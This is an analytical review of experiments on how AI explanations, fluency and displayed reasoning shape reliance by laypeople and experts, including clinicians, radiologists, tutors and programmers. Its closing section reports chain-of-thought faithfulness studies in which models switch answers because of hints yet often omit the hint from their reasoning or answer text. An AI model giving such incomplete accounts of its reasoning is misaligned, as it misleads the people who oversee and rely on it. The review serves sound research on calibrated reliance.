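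*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happens when AI models repeatedly pass a text on to one another. Readers found the texts more credible after about a hundred rounds than in their original form, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Their intentions to act on the information did not increase in the same way. The models had both polished the prose and made hedged language more assertive, so either change could have raised credibility.

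Researchers have studied fluency more in human-written science than in AI explanations. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which people read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. People who read the easier version agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgment and were less inclined to consult an expert. Easy wording could therefore make over-reliance more likely by making claims seem more credible and by making readers think they do not need to check them.

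Psychologists call this the *easiness effect*. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found it in animated videos too. Their 179 participants rated studies as more credible, and felt better able to evaluate them, when the videos used plain-language summaries instead of scientific abstracts. A video designed to counteract the bias made no difference.

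Earlier experiments that Salzmann and colleagues review found that easier texts were more persuasive to professional practitioners as well as to students and the general public, so some professional knowledge may not be enough to prevent the effect. In one experiment with false but plausible claims, warning labels made people less likely to agree, but they still found the easier texts more persuasive. In another, the effect appeared only when the claims fitted what readers already believed. In others, readers gave more credence to texts with scientific features such as references and details of methods, even though these can make a text harder to read.

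AI can make scientific writing simpler, but comparing AI text with human text does not isolate the effect of fluency. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, asked GPT-4 to summarise papers from their abstracts and compared the results with the researchers' own summaries for general readers. He gave 274 people summaries from the pairs that differed most in their use of common words. Readers of the AI versions thought the scientists more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. Oppenheimer found the opposite for intelligence.

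GPT-4 may also have chosen different facts or emphasised different points, although Markowitz found that the AI summaries were still simpler after he controlled for their broad subject. In another experiment, people understood the research better after reading the AI versions. Simple wording can therefore help readers as well as persuade them, especially if understanding an explanation lets them notice that it is wrong.

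It is also difficult to simplify a text without changing its claims. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields preferred AI simplifications for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But replacing technical terms with general phrases made the summaries less precise. For example, "NP-hard" has an exact meaning in computer science that "very difficult" does not convey. A novice who finds the simpler sentence more believable could be responding to the easier wording or to the weaker claim. A computer scientist might trust the same sentence less because it is less exact.

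## Medical experiments comparing clinicians with less trained readers

A doctor can often check an AI's diagnosis against medical knowledge that a patient does not have. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues showed AI diagnoses of skin conditions to 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. They conclude that written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, while experienced physicians resisted its mistakes. The evidence is fairly good for laypeople but much weaker for physicians.

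### Laypeople judging moles

The laypeople first read a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), such as an irregular border. They then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers picked the photographs so that an image-recognition model diagnosed ten correctly and two incorrectly.

One group saw only the image model's diagnosis and its confidence. The others saw the diagnosis with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and prompted it to list the reasons in bullet points that a layperson could follow. When the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma,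 GPT-4V listed the different shapes of the mole's two halves as a reason for the diagnosis.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had seen the AI's diagnosis.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

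Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same changes for written explanations, based on the *Nature Medicine* version. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations did not significantly raise accuracy when the AI was right or significantly lower it when the AI was wrong. But they significantly widened the accuracy gap between the two situations, by 11.3 points. This is reasonable evidence that written explanations made people's accuracy depend more on the AI's.

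This looks like a greater readiness to accept the AI's answers, with little change in discrimination. Before seeing the AI's diagnoses, laypeople were right 69.7% of the time. If both groups started from that figure on every kind of photograph, their final answers would have matched the AI's about as often as this:

| Estimate for laypeople | Diagnosis only | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 78.3% | 83.1% |
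| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 44.9% | 51.4% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.33 | −0.50 |

If the photographs that the AI got wrong were also harder for people, both values of d′ would be lower but still close together.

Written explanations gave the best overall result because the AI was correct on 10 of the 12 photographs. At the same rates, they would beat the diagnosis alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The harm from a few missed melanomas could still outweigh that advantage.

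In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. This is true of the averages, partly because people who start at about 70% can gain at most 30 points from good advice but can lose up to 70 from bad advice.

### What made the explanations persuasive

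Xu and colleagues suggest that laypeople found the written explanations persuasive because a fluent story is easier to take in than a heat map. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They varied neither the length nor the tone of the explanations. They told GPT-4V to keep the explanations as short as possible and to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that the second instruction may have made the tone more confident.

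The content of the explanations could also persuade a careful reader, because they pointed to particular features of the mole using the same warning signs that people had just learned about. Similar photographs, which contain no prose, changed accuracy in the same directions as the written explanations, but by less.

Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from heat maps. There was no significant difference when the explanations were good. Poor text was more persuasive than poor images, which suggests that people were responding to something besides the quality of the evidence.

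Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's estimates lean that way, since poor written explanations raised accuracy by about 10 points more than good ones when the AI was right. But that figure combines two estimates, neither of which was statistically significant.

Overall, laypeople's confidence rose by about two points whether they saw the diagnosis alone or with an explanation. When the AI was wrong, however, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other displays.

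### The physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without examining the patients or knowing their histories. The photographs covered dozens of skin conditions, and the AI was wrong about 2.5 of the 12 on average.

Before seeing the AI's diagnosis, the physicians ranked the right condition first 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points with any display, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience.

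But a physician who is already wrong can adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate. Suppose 100 physicians see a photograph that the AI has misdiagnosed, and 12 of them know the right answer. If the other 88 copied the AI's mistake, the group's accuracy would still be 12%. It would fall only if some of the 12 gave up their right answer. The laypeople had only two options, so anyone who switched to a wrong AI diagnosis had been right beforehand, and every such switch lowered the group's accuracy. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers would have to count how often physicians changed their diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

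The physicians may also have been reluctant to take advice of any kind. If the AI's wrong diagnoses left their accuracy unchanged, the whole gain came from the roughly 80% of cases where the AI was right, and accuracy on those cases rose by about 27 points. Since the physicians had started out wrong on nearly 90% of them, the AI's right diagnosis corrected a wrong first choice only about 30% of the time. They were more willing to list it as one of their three diagnoses, and the share of cases with the right condition somewhere in the list rose by 43.5 points.

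Written explanations seemed to help the physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but, as Digital Health Insights notes, the difference was not statistically significant.

If the difference is real, it does not show that the explanations helped physicians resist mistakes. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations lowered the gain by 10.0 points when the AI was right and improved the result by only 2.8 points when it was wrong. Neither dilution nor discounting would make a correct diagnosis less convincing. The physicians may have noticed faults in the explanations, as the neuroscience experts apparently did in 2008, and then rejected correct diagnoses.

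### Medical students on the same task

To make a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease, and both differences were significant.

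This measure does not separate deference from ignorance. If the AI misdiagnoses two cases, a physician who ignores it and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly will get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²) and so count as deferential. A student who also ignores the AI but has only a 7.8% chance on each case will count as deferential 85% of the time. That gap is as large as the one the researchers found, even though neither person took any advice. The researchers adjusted for knowledge of skin disease, but only by dividing people into more and less knowledgeable groups.

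In the preprint, participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. Participants with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely than that same group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preprint therefore does not show a steady rise in resilience with experience, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes physicians' resilience as rising directly with clinical experience.

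The same measure also weakens a finding about laypeople. Before they saw the AI's diagnoses, the deferential laypeople were less accurate than the others (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But to avoid the label, a person had to be right about at least one of the two photographs that the AI got wrong, and most who did so had probably been right about it from the start. Being right about one more of the 12 photographs adds 8.3 points to a person's initial accuracy, which is more than the whole 6.7-point gap. Among the physicians, the gap was 19.4 points, too large to explain entirely in this way.

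Scores on three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers give better evidence of a difference in how people handled advice. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and takes 40 days to cover a loaf, and participants had to work out when it would cover half. Physicians and students who did better on the puzzles were less likely to be deferential, even after the researchers adjusted for medical role, experience and knowledge of skin disease. A habit of checking one's first answer may protect people independently of their knowledge of the subject.

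### Physicians' confidence and accuracy

Written explanations may have helped physicians judge how much to trust themselves. Before they saw the AI's diagnoses, their confidence was barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, a significant difference. The correlation persisted even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened it.

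Xu and colleagues call this better calibration, but the correlation could be perfect even if every physician were 50 points too confident. The correlation also seems to compare physicians with one another. If so, it shows that the more confident physicians were more often right, but not whether each physician was more confident about their right answers than about their wrong ones. A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies a group of only about 26 physicians, too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

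The physicians' average confidence rose by 3.5 points with written explanations and by 1.8 points with the diagnosis alone. Written explanations therefore raised their confidence most, even though they improved accuracy least, but the differences between displays could be due to chance.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some diagnosed each photograph themselves, then saw the AI's diagnosis and answered again. Others gave their first answer with the AI's diagnosis on screen and their second after it had disappeared.

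Seeing the AI's diagnosis first seemed to make people more deferential. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when it came first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so the two groups should have been equally knowledgeable on average. That makes the deferential share a fairer measure here than in the comparison with students.

But the result is fragile. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with an average of 19 in each, so the 19-point gap amounts to about four people. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the gap fell to 12.1 points and was not statistically significant. Among laypeople, the deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant for any display. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead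 author, Orson Xu, describing "particularly strong deference" when physicians saw written explanations first, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

Judging the case before seeing the AI's diagnosis made almost no difference to final accuracy. Laypeople who judged first ended up half a point more accurate and physicians who did so ended up 2 points less accurate, but neither difference was significant. Judging first did not stop people from benefiting from the AI, and physicians who judged first improved by about 20 points when they saw its diagnosis.

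Other research supports showing the AI's answer early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) that, in work on older diagnostic software, suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Both results make sense if an early suggestion carries more weight, which helps when the suggestion is right and does harm when it is wrong. Zewe describes a compromise in which users commit to a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

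### Explanation formats for radiologists

Earlier studies of AI and medical images disagree about whether expertise protects people. Xu and colleagues cite Tschandl and colleagues, who found that experts used AI better than non-experts, and Gaube and colleagues, who found that wrong advice misled doctors too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. In a related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, though 20 did worse with the explanations.

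Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of a written explanation matters to specialists. They gave 20 real cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which had been prompted to diagnose the patient, to list and explain several possible diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain the reasoning step by step.

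| | No AI | Short answer | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | – | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| AI's main diagnosis correct | – | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | – | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI, and it also did significantly better than the groups that saw short answers or lists. The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations but hardly helped, so length alone cannot explain the benefit.

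Spitzer and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the AI's output, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took. After this adjustment, the gain from step-by-step explanations fell to 4.6 points, and radiologists with lists did 4.8 points worse than those without AI. The smaller gain doesn't show that length caused the part that disappeared, because the format largely determined how long the output was and no statistical adjustment can reliably separate the effects of format and length.

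The formats also differed in how often they were right. One patient had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and tumours in several other parts of the body. The step-by-step explanation gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye, while the list put a different cancer first and did not mention melanoma. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version of this case therefore got a better answer as well as a fuller explanation.

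The step-by-step answers gave the right diagnosis in one more case out of 20 than the short answers did. Radiologists accepted about 92% of the right step-by-step diagnoses. They also accepted about 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, so they can have been right at most 70% of the time when the AI was wrong. One extra right diagnosis would therefore account for about 1 to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference in average accuracy between the two groups.

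### Which diagnoses the radiologists accepted

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Spitzer and colleagues counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's. For the lists, they counted matches with the first diagnosis.

| Diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | List | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
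| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists often accepted wrong diagnoses from the AI. When the AI listed possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong and its explanation flawed, radiologists gave that first choice as their own answer 80.0% of the time. They did not record an answer before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell how many might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. But these were specialists working on cases in their own field, so the result counts against a general claim that experts resist AI errors.

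Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. They also cite a study by McDuff and colleagues, in which doctors who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses sometimes did worse than the AI alone. Each list also began with the most likely diagnosis and then explained why the others fitted less well, which could make the first seem to have been weighed against serious alternatives.

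The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's errors. It may have helped compared with lists, but radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations (30.4%) as with short answers that gave little or no reasoning (30.6%). If the reasoning had exposed errors that short answers hide, radiologists should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses with it.

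The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to flaws in the step-by-step reasoning. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound. For short answers and lists, acceptance was lower when the explanation was flawed. A mistake in one step may be easy to overlook among several correct ones, or the radiologists may have checked the diagnosis against the scan and skimmed the reasoning.

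These percentages come from few cases. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in four of the 20 cases with step-by-step explanations, five with short answers and seven with lists. The cases it got wrong were not all the same across the three formats, and some wrong diagnoses may have been more plausible than others.

To deal with this, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in all three formats. The advantage of step-by-step explanations disappeared. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with them, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without AI. Judging by the percentages, this comparison included only eight cases. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, it also leaves out cases where the AI's help made more of a difference. With accuracy already near 95%, there was little room for one format to beat another.

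Step-by-step explanations did better in a different analysis, in which the researchers kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a right answer were then about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with short answers, and 2.8 times as high as with lists. This adjustment does not account for some wrong diagnoses being more tempting than others, as they probably were. The experiment is good evidence that asking GPT-4 for step-by-step explanations led to better decisions, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from better diagnoses.

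Format still affected radiologists' performance on cases in their own subspecialty, such as brain scans for neuroradiologists. On these cases, radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 13.0 points more accurate than those without AI, close to the 12.2-point difference for the whole sample. They also did significantly better than those who saw lists. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so they did not seem to notice which one helped them most.

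Besides over-relying on GPT-4, radiologists in the step-by-step group also rejected some of its correct diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, including those that had its help. If the step-by-step group had accepted every diagnosis, including the wrong ones, they would have been right 80% of the time, which is better than they did.

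## Experiments with skilled users outside medicine

A skilled user who rejects an AI's wrong answer may have spotted the mistake or may just take less advice of every kind. Good judgment and general reluctance would both make them accept fewer wrong answers, but general reluctance would also make them accept fewer right ones, so their response to right answers can show which it is.

In an invented example, novices accept 90% of an AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while experts accept 60% of the wrong ones. The experts are better judges than the novices if they also accept 90% of the right answers. But if they accept only about 76%, their d′ is about 0.44, the same as the novices', and they are just harder to persuade.

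### Tutors judging praise

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant being specific and praising effort instead of just saying "good job". They first studied guidelines and examples, then judged 20 pieces of praise with each of five displays, four of which showed a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%.

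The table shows how often people's judgments matched the AI's verdict. In the first row, they could not see the verdict.

| Display | Tutors, AI right | Tutors, AI wrong | Non-tutors, AI right | Non-tutors, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.9% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 84.4% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 79.8% | 65.4% | 90.1% | 79.2% |
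| All three | 84.0% | 71.8% | 91.7% | 83.9% |

Written reasoning made people reject fewer correct verdicts but accept more wrong ones. Both effects were significant across the two groups combined, while highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. Reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy and took longer to read, with tutors spending about 10 seconds on each item with reasoning and 6 with the verdict alone.

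The first row shows that tutors who could not see the AI's verdicts made the same error on about half of the items it got wrong, so the AI caused only part of the 75.0% agreement with its wrong verdicts.

Tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than non-tutors, but also fewer right ones. With the verdict alone, d′ works out at 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for non-tutors, and with written reasoning at 0.34 and 0.37. The tutors were therefore more willing to overrule the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. This lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Across all five displays, tutors were right 71.2% of the time and non-tutors 74.7%. At the acceptance rates for the verdict alone, tutors would have done better only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time.

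The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the non-tutors 71.4%. Someone who called all the praise effective would have scored 65%. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the non-tutors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who can check an answer, but it suggests that people with professional training may overrule an AI more often even when they judge no better than people without it.

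The tutors also showed no sign of giving the written reasoning less weight than non-tutors did. Adding it to the verdict raised the tutors' acceptance of wrong verdicts by 9.0 points, compared with 4.2 for non-tutors, and their acceptance of right ones by 5.0 points, compared with 1.9. However, the non-tutors had less room for an increase, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

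### Quiz players with AI teammates

The participants in Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*, had more clearly relevant skills. They were 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a competitive academic quiz, who formed nine teams and played 24 games with AI teammates. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and could change its own. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time.

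When a team was wrong and an AI could have helped, the team missed the help 3.9% of the time. When a team was right, the AIs misled it 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the bigger problem. These percentages come from 998 and 666 occasions. The two sets should not overlap, but they total 1,664, more than the study's 1,440 decisions, so the percentages may not be exact.

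The comparison is also uneven because at least one AI agreed with the team on 604 of the 666 occasions when the team was right, so the team had little reason to change its answer. On the other 62, teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time. When teams were wrong and neither AI gave the same wrong answer, they missed the help only 2.0% of the time. So when neither AI agreed with them, teams were misled more often than they missed help. About half of the missed help came from 31 occasions when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer on 64.5% of those occasions.

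Teams often switched because they had no firm answer of their own. But even when they were confident and neither AI agreed with them, they gave up wrong answers 91.7% of the time and right ones only 8.9%. General reluctance to switch would not explain this difference. The players could evidently tell good advice from bad, although the 8.9% represents only about five mistakes.

Explanations seem to have played a small part in this. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. Teams relied on agreement between the two AIs in about 55% of cases, their own knowledge in about 35%, an explanation in about 4%, and a confidence score in about 2%.

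Gor and colleagues tested how well 57 features of explanations predicted which of two explanations a team would choose. The presence of quotation marks alone predicted the choice 70% of the time, similarity in meaning to the question 66%, and words shared with the question 63%. These features poorly predicted whether the AI was right. An AI model's ratings of whether the explanation addressed what the question asked (76%) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%) predicted correctness better, but hardly predicted what players chose. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature that ranked highly for predicting both correctness and players' choices.

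Skilled players can respond to surface cues too, though length was not among the strongest. A quotation can also be useful, because players can check it against the question. In one game, a team had the same answer as an AI that was 95% confident, but switched to the answer of another AI that was only 80% confident because a player trusted its citation more. The second answer was right. The researchers did not vary the explanations, and without novices for comparison, they could not test whether skill affected which explanations people preferred.

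### Self-image and familiarity with AI

The tutors may have overruled the AI because they saw themselves as experts. Wolczynski and colleagues studied this kind of self-image in 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and could then change their choice. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which are the ones in the table.

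| Accepted the AI's recommendation | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

All the advice was good, so the self-rated experts cannot have rejected it because they noticed mistakes. Rejecting the advice was not always an error, because when people had already chosen a good option, the AI recommended the other good one. But the self-rated experts accepted less advice even after the researchers adjusted for this.

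When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts became less willing to take it. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later, so they later rejected most of the corrections they needed. When the AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention helped by sparing self-rated experts some of the effort of weighing advice against their own judgment. These participants did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point rise in acceptance.

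Users' confidence in their own answer to a particular question has a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but in an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

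Familiarity with AI may also make people harder to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people used information such as grades and unpaid fees to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw highlighting, a bar chart or text showing which facts had most influenced the prediction.

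The table shows how often people who saw the text switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from theirs.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 |

People without AI experience switched to the AI's prediction almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience followed fewer predictions of both kinds, which suggests a general reluctance to follow the AI. But the difference between the groups was larger for wrong predictions, so the experienced group may also have been better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

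People with AI experience also seem to have given the text less weight. In the study's statistical model, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people without AI experience and by about 1.8 for people with it. The people who saw no explanation had taken part in an earlier round with a different AI, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

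This is the best evidence in these experiments that a group of users resisted written explanations in particular, but it is not strong, because Spillner and colleagues looked for patterns after collecting the data and this was the only one of several possible interactions that was significant. AI experience did not help people who saw bar charts containing the same kind of information. They switched to wrong predictions 59.0% of the time and to right ones 53.0%. Self-rated knowledge of the subject made no significant difference to switching. No participant reported a job that would make them an expert in student support.

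Many participants may not have read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with their choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

### The same cue at different levels of skill

The tutors, the self-rated experts and the physicians in the dermatology experiment seem to have been generally reluctant to take advice. The physicians often kept a wrong first choice when the AI was right. The quiz players and the radiologists do not fit this pattern. The radiologists accepted most of the AI's right diagnoses and many of its wrong ones. None of these comparisons directly tests whether expertise reduces the effect of a surface cue.

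To test whether experts are less swayed than novices by an explanation's length, fluency or tone, researchers would have to show both groups the same right and wrong answers and change only one of those features. A limited search, mainly of recent computer-science papers, found no such experiment. Wood and colleagues compared the effects of long and short arguments on readers with different levels of knowledge, but people wrote the arguments, and the topic was a matter of opinion. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers responded to length, but there were no novices for comparison. Lawyers have also filed court documents containing AI-invented citations, although they had the training to check them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares empty and useful explanations of chess puzzles, but it tests what learners understand afterwards, not whether strong players are less impressed by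 the empty ones.

The closest experiment is in Li, Treude and Turel's *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025). They gave 173 programmers up to ten minutes to solve a coding problem, then showed them a solution from ChatGPT and let them revise their own. Some of the ChatGPT solutions included comments, which are notes that explain the code without affecting what it does. To measure adoption, they calculated how closely each person's final code resembled the AI's, ignoring the comments.

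Comments increased adoption by about a third of a standard deviation. The estimated effect fell by only 0.015 standard deviations for each standard deviation of additional expertise, which Li and colleagues measured with self-ratings and years of experience. They had expected the effect to shrink with expertise, but conclude that comments encourage adoption regardless of expertise.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. The reported p-value of 0.922 implies a margin of error of about 0.30 either way, so for a programmer one standard deviation above average in expertise, comments might have almost no effect or nearly twice the average effect. Few participants were veterans, as half had two to five years of programming experience.

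Comments make an answer longer, but they can also help someone understand the code, which may matter more to people who know less. A participant in *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study of software testing, said that even simple clarifications could build confidence when the topic was less familiar. Li and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers may instead take comments as a sign of good code. If so, they are relying on a surface cue, since an AI can comment faulty code just as neatly. The code itself may also have differed between the two versions, because ChatGPT wrote them in response to separate prompts.

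Every solution was correct, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. Participants could also run their code against ten hidden tests, so even inexperienced programmers could check it. Experts might have had a larger advantage if the solutions had been wrong and there had been no tests. Gao and colleagues propose a similar improvement to their code-review experiment, which would compare correct and flawed recommendations at each level of explanation. Adding novices and experts to that design would come close to testing whether explanations affect the two groups' reliance differently.

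Palod and colleagues included wrong answers. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 58.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning trace. When they said they knew the answer, their accuracy was 80.0% without the trace and 63.6% with it. Seeing the reasoning may therefore help people who cannot solve a problem but distract those who already know the answer. However, few participants knew the answers to such hard problems, so the drop from 80.0% to 63.6% could easily be due to chance.

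## Experiments on displayed reasoning: when it persuades and when it informs

A reasoning display *informs* readers if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by leading them to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. It *persuades* them if it makes them more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. Many displays do both. If acceptance rises by 15 percentage points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, readers have become more accepting overall and also better at telling the two apart.

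The effect of displayed reasoning has to be measured against what readers can do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) builds a formal method on this idea. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that tasks differ substantially in how much explanations can add to what people can do alone. It therefore suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

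### Displayed reasoning as a record of how the model worked

People often take an explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT before running their main experiment. Nine of them thought its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers, often because the explanations came in steps or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view.

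To test whether a trace leaves out something that affected the answer, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a complete trace would mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Young describes, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

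The text that accompanies the final answer can leave out even more than the reasoning trace. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answer texts. Someone who reads only the answer text would therefore usually not learn about the hint.

Some displayed steps also seem to make no difference to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in several general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, compared with 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on school mathematics problems. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes evidence from models' internal activity that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning.

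These tests have limits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and leaving out one influence does not make the rest of the trace false.

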